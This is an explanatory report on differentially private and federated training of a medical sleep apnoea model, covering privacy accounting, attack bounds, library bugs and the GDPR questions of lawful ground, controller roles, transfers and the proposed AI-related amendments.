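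4. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to every entry of the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ at 4, the noise in each entry is typically four times as large as the most that one person can contribute.
5. **Update.** It divides the noisy sum by 600 and moves the model a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
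6. **Accounting.** It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

When C is 1, dividing by 600 reduces the noise to about 0.0067 per entry. If most of the 600 gradients point in a similar direction, their average can have a length close to 1, so the model can still learn a pattern that many patients share. One patient's contribution to the average has a length of at most 1/600, which is too small to stand out from the noise.

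The noise still adds up across parameters, so in a model with a million of them, the noise vector has a length of about 6.7, which is more than the maximum length of the average gradient. This is why DP-SGD works best with small models and large batches.

### Counting the total privacy loss

The running example uses a noise multiplier of 4, batches of 600 from 60,000 people, 10,000 steps and a δ of 0.00001. Each person takes part in about 100 steps.

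The simplest way to calculate the total ε is to add up the ε of every step, which gives more than 100. Abadi and colleagues compare two better methods at the same settings. The strongest general theorem available to them gave an ε of 9.34, and their own method, the moments accountant, gave about 1.26.

The moments accountant works with the privacy loss of a step, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the observed result is with the person than without. Because of the noise, the loss is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and over thousands of steps the ups and downs partly cancel. The method bounds the loss's moments, a set of averages (one for each order λ) that can simply be added up over the steps. It then converts the total into an ε:

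ε = (total moment at order λ + ln(1/δ)) / λ

The accountant computes ε for many values of λ and keeps the lowest. Recalculating the example confirms the 2016 figure. The lowest ε comes at λ = 19, where the total moment is 12.4 and ln(1/δ) is 11.5, so ε is 23.9 / 19, or 1.26. ε rises only to 1.38 if δ is ten times smaller. The six organisations would do better to report the smaller δ, because the larger one, 0.00001 or one in 100,000, is not far below one in 60,000.

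Newer accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss and usually give lower totals. The 10,000 small steps behave almost like a single release with Gaussian noise, and that approximation gives a total of about 0.95 for the example. Newer accountants improve the estimate without making the training more private.

For a given δ, ε is roughly proportional to the sampling rate and to the square root of the number of steps, and inversely proportional to the noise multiplier. Taking four times as many steps would roughly double ε. Training on twice as many people, with the same batch size and number of steps, would halve the sampling rate and so roughly halve ε.

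### What an attacker could still learn

The false-alarm rate of a membership inference attack is the proportion of people outside the training data whom it wrongly flags as members. Under differential privacy, the share of members that any attack catches is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*).

At an ε of 1.26, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 1% correctly identifies at most about 3.5% of the people whose data was in the training set. The same factor of about 3.5 limits how much the model can change an attacker's belief about one person. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the person's data was used can become at most about 78% sure after seeing the model.

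| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Members caught at 1% false alarms, at most | Belief that starts at 50% rises to, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 72% |
| 1.26 | 3.5 | 3.5% | 78% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At an ε of 8, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that is almost always right. It is useful only against attackers who need a false-alarm rate below about one in 3,000.

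Each (ε, δ) pair is one point on a curve, though, and the whole curve gives tighter limits. Under the Gaussian approximation that gave 0.95, an attack with a 1% false alarm rate identifies at most about 1.9% of members in the running example. For similar training with an ε of 8 at a δ of 0.00001, the limit is about 25%. Knowing only that ε is 8 doesn't establish that limit, because other procedures with the same ε may leak more. A developer who wants to claim it also has to publish the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

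These limits assume a very well-informed attacker. Abadi and colleagues allow for someone who has the model's parameters, knows exactly how the training worked and controls all the other records. Most real attackers know much less and will be less successful than the limits allow.

### One record, one person or one hospital

The calculation above treats each of the 60,000 people as one unit. Many training programs instead treat each row of data as a unit, and a patient may have several rows. If a patient has five recordings and the guarantee covers one recording, her ε is roughly five times as large, about 6.3, and her δ rises from 0.00001 to about 0.002. An app user with forty nights of recordings would have an ε of about 50, at which the formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection.

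Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important to real-world privacy, in many ways, than ε. In one of their examples, which uses taxi data, a guarantee for each trip hides any single journey but not the address where someone goes every evening. Similarly, a guarantee for each night could hide one bad night's sleep without hiding that the person has sleep apnoea.

To protect all of a person's records together, a developer can keep at most a fixed number of records from each person and add correspondingly more noise, or average the gradients from all of a person's records and clip the result. The second option suits the running example better, because an app user with forty nights of records then has no more influence than a hospital patient with one.

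Neither option helps if the same person appears at two organisations. A patient at one of the Californian hospitals may also use the sleep app, and neither organisation would know. That person is counted as two people and has an ε of up to about 2.5. Finding such overlaps would require comparing identifiers between organisations, which creates its own privacy risk.

The organisations could also try to hide whether a whole hospital took part, but with only six participants, all present in every round, the noise needed would obscure the sum. Hiding a whole participant makes more sense if the app company trains on its users' phones, because each phone usually holds one person's data.

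Cebere and colleagues also point out that similar-looking privacy guarantees can rest on different comparisons. Some compare datasets with and without a person, while others compare datasets in which one person replaces another. Replacing a person can change the clipped sum by 2C instead of C, so the same noise gives a weaker guarantee under the second comparison.

### Who adds the noise

In a federated project, either the coordinator or each organisation can add the noise. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) uses "local" for noise added at each institution, while Near and Darais use it for noise that each individual adds to their own data before anyone else receives it. The table applies these options to one step of the running example, with about 100 people from each organisation and a noise multiplier of 4.

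| Who adds noise | Amount each adds (standard deviation) | Noise in the total | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 4C | 4C | The coordinator, which receives exact updates |
| Six organisations together, with secure aggregation | 1.6C | 4C | The other organisations not to pool what they know with the coordinator |
| Each organisation, enough to protect its own update | 4C | 9.8C | Only the organisation that holds the person's data |
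| Each person | 4C | At least 98C | Nobody |

The standard deviation of summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributors. If six organisations each add noise of 1.6C, the total is therefore about 4C, and the result is as accurate as if the coordinator had added that noise. Secure aggregation makes this possible because the coordinator never receives an individual update protected by only 1.6C.

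However, if the other five organisations shared their updates and noise with the coordinator, only the last organisation's noise of 1.6C would remain. By the same accounting, the ε for its patients would rise from 1.26 to about 3.5. They would still have some protection, but they would have none if a dishonest coordinator added the noise.

When each organisation adds only part of the noise, the accounting is simple only if they combine their results after every step, which means 10,000 rounds of communication. If each organisation instead takes 100 steps between rounds, it needs enough noise to protect its update on its own, and the total noise is about 2.4 times as large.

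For six institutions with reliable connections, many small rounds are probably the better choice. If 10,000 rounds prove too slow, each organisation should add the full 4C of noise rather than trust the coordinator, because it is a company that wants to sell the model.

### What it costs in accuracy

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medical machine learning. The studies report accuracy in different ways, so the figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

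| Data | Measure | No differential privacy | Larger ε | Smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Ranking accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 (ε = 7.9) | 0.84 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans | Ranking accuracy | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.92 (ε = 0.5) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Share correct | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin photographs | Share correct | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |
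| Tables of patient data | Ranking accuracy | 0.98 | 0.92 (ε = 10) | 0.70 (ε = 1) |
| Time series | Share correct | 88% | 78% (ε = 10) | 75% (ε = 2) |

The studies in the last two rows used methods other than DP-SGD. Their data is the closest to the sleep project's, and their losses are large. But a study of brain-wave and sensor data in the same review lost only 0.6 percentage points at an ε of 1. Another found that chest X-ray models performed almost as well at outside hospitals at an ε of 1 as without noise. The six organisations cannot predict their own loss from these figures and will have to measure it.

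An ε of 8 in theory permits an almost perfect membership attack, so the formal guarantee is not strong at values of 5 to 10, although the review classes them as strong protection. Many of the studies that report little loss of accuracy used values in that range, so they do not show that a model can stay accurate under a strict guarantee.

Starting from a model already trained on other data helps a great deal. In one chest X-ray study, models trained from scratch with DP-SGD failed to learn anything useful, while those that started from a pretrained model stayed accurate. The privacy guarantee does not cover the pretraining data, so the sleep project would need to pretrain on recordings that are public and lawful to use.

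Mohammadi and colleagues also found that researchers mostly chose small networks and avoided batch normalisation, a common component that mixes information from all the patients in a batch, which makes it hard to compute a separate gradient for each patient. Accuracy can also drop more for some groups of patients than for others.

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, shows the computation needed to train a language model with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained the one-billion-parameter model this way from the start, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with an average batch of 517,989 text sequences. The data held about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so each step used roughly one sequence in 25,000. Because that fraction was so small, a noise multiplier of only 0.61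 was enough.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models trained with differential privacy are now about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. They tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from a training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no copying in about a million samples, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy copied some.

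However, the unit of privacy is only a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units, so a person whose details appear in many web pages gets much less protection than an ε of 2 applied to each person would provide.

### How NIST says to judge a claim

NIST published the final version of Near and Darais's draft in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It keeps the draft's pyramid of the things a guarantee depends on and its list of "privacy hazards". According to NIST, the changes made the language more precise. The publication is guidance and does not set a threshold that a guarantee must meet.

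The draft's pyramid has ε at the top. Below it, in order, are the unit of privacy, the choice of algorithm and the correctness of the code, security and access control, assumptions about who can be trusted, and, at the base, how the organisation collects its data. Each level relies on those below it. For example, if a hospital loses its raw recordings in a data breach, the noise in its model does not protect them, and noise added by the coordinator does not protect anyone from the coordinator.

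Near and Darais consider an ε of 1 or less a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They note that many deployments use values up to 20 and that experiments have found some of the larger values inadequate, though this depends heavily on the situation.

They also warn against comparing values of ε when δ or the unit differs. The same guarantee can be reported as an ε of 1.45 with a δ of 0.01, or as an ε of 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰. A developer who quoted only the first ε would make the product look three times as private as one who quoted only the second.

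### Where claims go wrong

**The sampling does not match the accounting.** The calculation that gives 1.26 assumes that the software picks each person independently at every step. Abadi and colleagues, like many developers since, instead shuffled the data and split it into equal batches because that is faster. Each person appears exactly once per pass through the data, and the true ε can be higher than reported. VaultGemma's developers avoided this by sampling at random, padding or trimming each batch to a fixed size, and using accounting designed for that method. Padding took up less than 2% of the batch.

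**The budget doesn't cover tuning.** Developers usually train several models with different clipping limits, learning rates and sizes, and keep the best. Each trial uses the patients' data, and choosing between trials reveals a little more. Ten trials with an ε of 1.26 each total 12.6 if the values are simply added. Better methods give a lower total when the developer publishes only the best model, but tuning on the patients' data always adds some privacy loss. The sleep project could avoid most of that loss by tuning on public recordings.

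**Bugs in the code can break the privacy guarantee.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists bugs that earlier researchers found in many implementations, including those of DP-SGD, and some of these bugs broke the guarantee completely. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They ran each program on two datasets that differed in one record and replayed the same random results, so any remaining difference between the runs came from the data. They also checked whether the record changed the inputs by more than the program assumed when it set the noise.

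Some of the errors were severe. In Synthcity, which generates artificial data, the noise could fall to zero at certain settings. SmartNoise, a library for private statistics, capped extreme values but calculated a result from the uncapped data, so one outlier could have an unlimited effect. The engine from the software company MOSTLY AI ran two noisy calculations on the same column but counted the privacy loss from only one. Diffprivlib built its list of possible outcomes, such as diagnoses, from the data, so its output could reveal the presence of a single patient with a rare condition.

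The fault in Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, matters less here. Opacus calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of people in the dataset, which is itself private information. With 60,000 people, removing one changes the expected batch size from 600 to 599.99. The fault does matter for very small datasets. Cebere and colleagues found no other fault in Opacus, but they stopped testing each program at its first bug, so their count is a minimum.

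Medical recordings often contain gaps, which can also cause trouble. Software often stores a missing reading as NaN ("not a number"), which can pass through the clipping step unclipped because every comparison with it is false. Of the libraries Cebere and colleagues tested for this, only Google's handled such values correctly every time.

Near and Darais recommend using well-tested libraries instead of writing one's own code. That is still good advice, but the 2026 audit shows that using a known library is not enough. The coordinator should also run tests like these on the finished training program and show the results to the hospitals.

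### Choosing values for the sleep project

None of the four laws that govern the project sets a value for ε, and neither does NIST. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the NIST guidelines, says there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". *FedMamba-IoMT*, a 2026 paper on detecting intrusions in networks of medical devices, notes that healthcare has no agreed standard and that published values range from 0.1 to 10. The organisations therefore have to choose a value and be able to defend it.

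They hold health data and will give the model to a commercial company, so an ε of about 1 for each person, with a δ of 0.000001, is a sensible target. The settings in the running example come close to it. If the model is then too inaccurate to use, they should start from a pretrained model, use fewer parameters or recruit more patients before they reduce the noise. If they still need an ε above about 4, the limits in the attack table are too loose to be reassuring, and they would have to rely on the full curve and on testing the model with real attacks.

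Whatever they choose, *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of eye-care research, advises reporting the privacy budget together with the accuracy it cost. Mohammadi and colleagues found that many studies leave out δ, the accounting method or both. For the sleep project, a claim that outsiders can check would include:

- ε, δ and the unit of privacy, including whether a neighbouring dataset removes a person or replaces one;
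- the noise multiplier, clipping limit, sampling method and rate, number of steps and accounting method;
- who added the noise and whom the patients have to trust;
- how many trial runs used the patients' data, and whether ε includes them;
- the model's accuracy with and without the noise, measured separately at each organisation;
- the name and version of the software, and the results of any audit.

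## Finding a lawful ground and assigning responsibility under the GDPR

A small epsilon limits what the sleep apnoea model reveals about a patient, but it does not give a hospital permission to train on that patient's records. The three EU hospitals need one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR for any use of personal data. Sleep recordings are health data, so the hospitals also need an exception to Article 9's ban on using special categories of data. Legitimate interest, an Article 6 ground, is therefore not enough on its own. Explicit consent and research under national law are the most realistic routes for hospital records.

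### Why neither technique supplies a ground

The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including consulting, using, altering and erasing it. A hospital that computes a model update is processing personal data even though the recordings never leave the hospital, because it reads each patient's recording and measures the model's error on it. Differentially private training is also processing, because the software computes each patient's exact gradient before clipping it and adding noise. Even anonymising the records first is processing, because the software starts with identifiable records.

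In *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (2026), Marine Jacquemin of Maastricht University also concludes that the full range of GDPR duties will probably still apply to most hospital projects. Hospitals need to link records to patients in order to treat them, so they usually keep the key that connects a coded record to a name.

### Consent, public task or legitimate interest

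Three of the six grounds are realistic for training a model. The GDPR ranks none of them above the others, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of national supervisory authorities, notes in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

**Consent** has to be freely given, specific and informed, and patients must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The hospitals would have to ask 30,000 people, some of whom may have finished treatment years ago. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, which could bias the model. Patients may also feel unable to refuse a hospital they depend on, so the request has to make clear that refusing won't affect their care. In its favor, explicit consent also satisfies Article 9.

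**A task in the public interest** is a lawful ground only if EU or national law lays down the task. A university hospital with a legal mission to do research could rely on this ground for a study of sleep apnoea. Helping a Californian company build a product for sale is harder to fit under that mission. A study with its own research question, ethics approval and published results would be more convincing than a contract to supply data.

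**Legitimate interest** is not available to public authorities carrying out their tasks, which rules it out for most of what a public hospital does. A private hospital can use it, and so can the coordinating company if the GDPR applies to it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Fashion ID* (2019) that each joint controller needs a legitimate interest of its own, so a hospital cannot rely on the company's.

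### The three-step test

The EDPB adopted its opinion in December 2024, after the Irish authority asked how AI developers could show that legitimate interest was the right ground. A developer relying on that ground must meet three conditions and document its reasoning.

1. **There is a legitimate interest.** It must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the examples of building a chatbot to assist users and a system to detect fraud. "Estimating sleep apnoea risk from overnight recordings" would probably pass, while "improving our AI" is probably too vague.
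2. **The processing is necessary.** It has to serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way that works just as well. If a model that uses no personal data would do the job, training on personal data fails this step. Authorities also look at whether the amount of data is proportionate.
3. **People's interests do not override it.** The developer weighs the interest against the effects on the people in the data.

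The third step, the balancing test, depends on the kind of data, the number of people, how vulnerable they are and what could happen to them. It also depends on any benefits to them and whether they could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB says that mentioning the use in a privacy policy does not by itself prove that they could expect it. A patient who spent a night in a sleep clinic has little reason to expect that the recording will help a foreign company build a product.

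If the balance goes against the developer, extra safeguards can tip it back. Apart from purely technical measures, the EDPB's examples include:

- replacing names and other identifiers with codes or fake values;
- leaving time between assembling the data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights;
- offering an opt-out before training starts, with no reasons needed;
- erasing data on request even where the GDPR does not require it;
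- letting people report personal data that the model has reproduced;
- publicity that goes beyond the required notices, such as email campaigns or annual reports.

Measures that the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards. The EDPB used the same three-step test in its July 2026 *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a version for public consultation that covers only private organisations.

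### How courts and authorities judged Meta's training

The best-known use of the test concerns Meta's plan to train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of its main supervisor, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and revived it in April 2025. On 21 May 2025 the DPC announced that Meta had improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use, and added filters and de-identification. The DPC let the training go ahead and told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

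On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, an injunction against Meta's training. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to three facts: the posts were already public, users could object or make their posts private, and Meta removed details such as names and email addresses. The Hamburg data protection authority then dropped the urgent measures it had been preparing. In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because the foundation had waited too long, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

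These decisions are a weak precedent for the sleep project. The Cologne judgment came in interim proceedings and does not bind authorities or courts in other countries. Its reasoning on sensitive data relied partly on the fact that users had published their own, which hospital patients have not done, and that other people mentioned in posts could ask for removal. The Court of Justice had also been more sceptical in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about combining data for personalised services, where it doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of users who did not expect such large-scale use of their data.

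*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) presents the Irish Data Protection Commission's more recent thinking. It draws on the Commission's supervision of AI projects from 2021 to 2025 and has chapters on legal grounds and the right to object.

### The extra exception for health data

Even a developer who passes the balancing test cannot use health data without an Article 9 exception. In a 2023 case about a German medical assessment service, the Court of Justice confirmed that an organisation relying on the health care exception also needs a ground under Article 6. Four exceptions come closest to fitting the sleep project.

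| Exception in Article 9(2) | Would it cover the sleep project? |
|---|---|
| (a) Explicit consent | Yes, if the hospitals tell patients about the commercial use |
| (h) Care, diagnosis and running health services | Perhaps for a tool that a hospital builds for its own patients, but hardly for a product sold to others |
| (i) Public health, including the safety of medical devices | Only under a specific law, and more plausibly for monitoring a device than for developing one |
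| (j) Scientific research | Yes, if EU or national law provides for it and the hospitals apply the safeguards in Article 89 |

A recital in the GDPR, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, defines research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A commercial partner therefore does not disqualify the project from the research exception. Routine retraining of the product after it goes on sale would be harder to call research.

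Member states can add their own conditions for health data, and many have done so. If the three hospitals are in three countries, one might be able to use the research exception with an opt-out while another needs consent. The GDPR allows a project to mix grounds, but each hospital must tell its patients which ground it uses.

### Reusing data collected for care

The hospitals recorded their patients' sleep to treat them, and the GDPR restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. It treats scientific research as compatible if the Article 89 safeguards are in place. These safeguards must ensure data minimisation and can include pseudonymisation. Researchers must also work without identifiable data if that would serve the purpose.

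If the project does not count as research and patients have not consented, the hospitals must compare the purpose for which they collected the data with the purpose of training the model. Relevant factors include the link between the purposes, the context in which patients gave the data, its sensitivity, the possible consequences and any safeguards. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian case about a test database, the Court of Justice required a specific, logical and sufficiently close link. Treating a patient for suspected apnoea and building a commercial apnoea predictor both concern apnoea, but only the treatment benefits the patient. Federated learning and added noise can strengthen the safeguards, but they don't make the link between the purposes any closer.

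The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will open another route. From March 2029, when most of its rules on reuse start to apply, a company will be able to ask a public body for a permit to use health data for listed purposes, which include training algorithms for medical devices. Patients will be able to opt out. According to Jacquemin, the EU is already testing a federated design for it.

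### Where the techniques do count

Federated learning can make it harder to show that pooling personal data is necessary. In the hospital comparisons, federated models usually did about as well as models trained on pooled data, so a company that wants to copy 30,000 patients' recordings to one server would have to explain why a less intrusive method would not work as well. Differential privacy does not have the same effect, because it usually reduces accuracy and so does not work "just as well". However, the EDPB accepts that safeguards short of anonymity can help to meet the necessity condition.

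Differential privacy adds noise that lowers the chance that someone could identify a patient from the model, which reduces a potential harm to patients. In the legitimate-interests balancing test, however, this counts in the developer's favor only if no other part of the GDPR already requires it. The stronger the argument that the GDPR's security rules require differential privacy for hospital records, the less it counts as an extra safeguard. An unconditional opt-out is more likely to count because it goes beyond the GDPR's ordinary right to object.

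**Data minimisation.** *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes* (Lieftink, Ribeiro et al., 2024) reports interviews with 14 experts, half in federated learning and half in the GDPR, and a panel discussion with five of them. The experts agreed that federated learning preserves data minimisation better than traditional methods, because the central server receives only what it needs to update the model. They all thought it also helped with storage limitation, the rule against keeping data longer than necessary, because it doesn't create a second data store.

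Their views on other points were mixed. Several experts thought federated learning kept data to its approved purpose, but one objected that a model can still memorise data unless the developer adds differential privacy. Fairness and accuracy are harder to check when nobody can inspect all the records. The interviews date from spring 2021, before the attacks that recovered every record from a small network. Six of the seven federated learning experts had no experience with the GDPR, and six of the seven GDPR experts had none with federated learning. Their agreement is useful as informed opinion, but it is not evidence of how an authority would rule.

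**Protection by design and security.** Article 25 requires controllers to build the data protection principles into a system from the start, and Article 32 requires security that matches the risk. What each article requires depends partly on the state of the art and the cost. Neither requires a specific technique, so the hospitals could comply without differential privacy if they had a good alternative. Sending unprotected updates from a small network trained on tables of patient data would be hard to defend, because published attacks can reconstruct the data exactly from such updates. If patients sue after a breach, the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate.

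### Who is responsible

Under the GDPR, responsibility depends on who decides why and how to use the data, so the central aggregator in federated learning can be responsible even though the data stays with the hospitals. Jacquemin's table of roles lists the hospitals as controllers or joint controllers, and the aggregator as a controller, joint controller or processor depending on what it decides. Four rulings by the Court of Justice show that a party needs little control to count as a controller.

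| Case | What the organisation did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) | Ran a Facebook page, chose criteria for visitor statistics and received only anonymous figures | Joint controller with Facebook |
| *Jehovah's Witnesses* (2018) | Organised and encouraged door-to-door preaching, during which members took notes about the people they visited | Joint controller with the members, whether or not it could see the notes |
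| *Fashion ID* (2019) | Put Facebook's Like button on a shop's website | Joint controller for collecting and sending visitors' data, but not for what Facebook did with it later |
| *IAB Europe* (2024) | Wrote a standard that advertisers use to record people's consent choices | Joint controller for recording the choices, but not automatically for later uses |

The coordinating company in the running example decides more than any of these organisations did, so it would struggle to argue that it is only a processor. The limit in *Fashion ID* also applies, so the parties need to assess their roles separately for each operation.

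| Operation | Coordinating company | EU hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Recording sleep to treat patients | No role | Sole controller |
| Selecting and formatting records for training | Probably joint controller, if it specifies the inputs | Joint controller |
| Computing and sending updates | Joint controller | Joint controller |
| Averaging the updates | Joint controller | Joint controller |
| Selling the finished model | Sole controller, if the model still contains personal data | No role |

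A university or contractor that only averages the updates, on the controllers' instructions, would be a processor and would need a contract under Article 28. The three EU hospitals are probably joint controllers if they set the project's rules together. The Californian hospitals and the app company have a better argument that they are not joint controllers if they train only on their own records, receive no one else's updates and do not help run the project.

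Joint controllers must agree who does what and make the essence of the agreement available to patients. Organisations can be joint controllers even without an agreement, as the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app. Patients can exercise their rights against any joint controller, whatever the agreement's terms. Someone who suffers damage can claim the full amount from any controller that was involved in the unlawful processing and is responsible for the damage. That controller can then recover the others' shares from them.

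Lieftink and colleagues' experts thought that federated learning complicates accountability because no single party can check all the data, but the paper does not say who is a joint controller. For the sleep project, the sensible split makes each hospital responsible for its own notices, objections and data quality, and the company responsible for the training software, the privacy accounting and security on its side.

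### Sending updates to California

If a hospital's updates are still personal data, sending them to California is a transfer that needs its own legal basis. The settings that gave an epsilon of 1.26 use 10,000 rounds, so the three hospitals would send 30,000 updates in total. The GDPR's exceptions for special situations do not suit such regular transfers.

The simplest basis is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Under a Commission decision of July 2023, EU organisations can send personal data to American companies that have certified to the US Department of Commerce that they follow the framework's rules. The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance law. The EU's lower court, the General Court, upheld the new framework in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed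 to the Court of Justice. The hospitals should check the state of that appeal before they sign and have a fallback ready.

The usual fallback is the Commission's standard contractual clauses, which bind the recipient to EU standards. The sender must also assess whether American law would undermine the clauses and, if so, add protection. The Commission wrote the 2021 clauses for recipients not already bound by the GDPR, so they are poorly suited to a coordinating company that the GDPR covers directly. Certification under the framework avoids that problem.

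To limit what leaves the EU, a contractor there could combine the three hospitals' updates, add noise and send only the noisy total to California. That total may no longer be personal data, depending on the legal test for anonymity. With only three participants, though, collusion would be easier. If the contractor also handled the Californian updates, the group would be larger, but the contractor would have GDPR duties for that data too.

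### Telling patients and handling objections

A hospital that wants to use its patients' data for a new purpose must tell them beforehand. Article 13, which covers data that patients gave the hospital directly, has no exception for when telling everyone would take too much effort. Article 14, which covers data that an organisation got from elsewhere, has such an exception, but the EDPB reads it strictly. The coordinating company might be able to use this exception, but the hospitals probably cannot.

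The notice has to give the purpose, the legal ground, the recipients, the transfer to California and patients' rights, including the right to complain to a supervisory authority. It should also describe the technique accurately. "Your recordings never leave the hospital" would be true but misleading unless the notice also said that the hospital sends out updates computed from the recordings, and that these updates can reveal information about patients.

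If the lawful ground is legitimate interest or a public task, patients can object under Article 21 for reasons specific to their situation. The hospital must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. Only the hospital can match an objection to a record, so it has to remove the record before the next round of training. A waiting period before the first round makes objections much easier to handle, since the model has not yet been trained on the person's data.

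### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people at high risk, which includes processing health data on a large scale. Using a new kind of training on the records of thirty thousand patients would almost certainly qualify. The hospitals need to complete the assessment before training starts. They can share one assessment if their processing is similar, though each should check that it fits its own records and systems.

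The assessment describes the project, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to patients and sets out measures to address them. For the sleep project, it should cover the published attacks on model updates. It should also give the higher epsilon values for collusion and for patients whose data two organisations hold, because the headline figure of 1.26 alone would understate the risk.

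The hospitals must ask their data protection officers for advice and, where appropriate, seek patients' views. If the risk would still be high after the planned measures, they must consult the supervisory authority, which has up to eight weeks to reply and can take six more in complex cases. They should review the assessment whenever the project changes, for example if the company reduces the noise to improve accuracy.

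### The proposal to change the rules for AI

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two changes to the GDPR that bear directly on AI training. A new Article 88c would confirm that legitimate interest can be a lawful ground for developing and operating AI, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that ends up in training sets (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*).

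In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor favoured the AI ground if lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). They opposed a separate plan to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, took longer to agree on a position. In April their draft rejected Article 88c outright, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June the Council took the package off its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). By September Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had reintroduced the AI ground as Article 88bis. The governments' ambassadors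 agreed on a position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreed position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises the Council's text on AI:

- Organisations may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, without asking for consent. The balancing test remains, because it is part of that ground.
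- Safeguards and the right to object apply to all personal data used for AI, whatever the legal ground.
- Sensitive data may be in the training set only incidentally and as a residue. Developers may not collect it on purpose and must delete what they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The Council kept the current definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymised data.

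Supporters mainly promise lower costs and more certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, but Cornelißen notes that lawyers have disputed whether they can, so an explicit rule would settle the question. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Industry groups wanted the Council to go further. In June, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) argued against sacrificing competitiveness for speed.

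The sharpest criticism comes from noyb, the privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Its *AI* (2026) calls the agreement "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the text would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including decades-old chats and posts and data about people who were never customers. It also says the safeguards add nothing because they repeat existing duties.

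That goes too far on both points, if Cornelißen's summary is right. The ground the text refers to still includes a balancing test, so a developer could lose. The right to object now applies mainly to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, and extending it to every AI use would be new. But noyb is right that the text sets few concrete limits. A court that reads Article 88bis as a sign that lawmakers favour AI development may well decide the balancing test in the developer's favour more readily, and people can object only if they know about the training.

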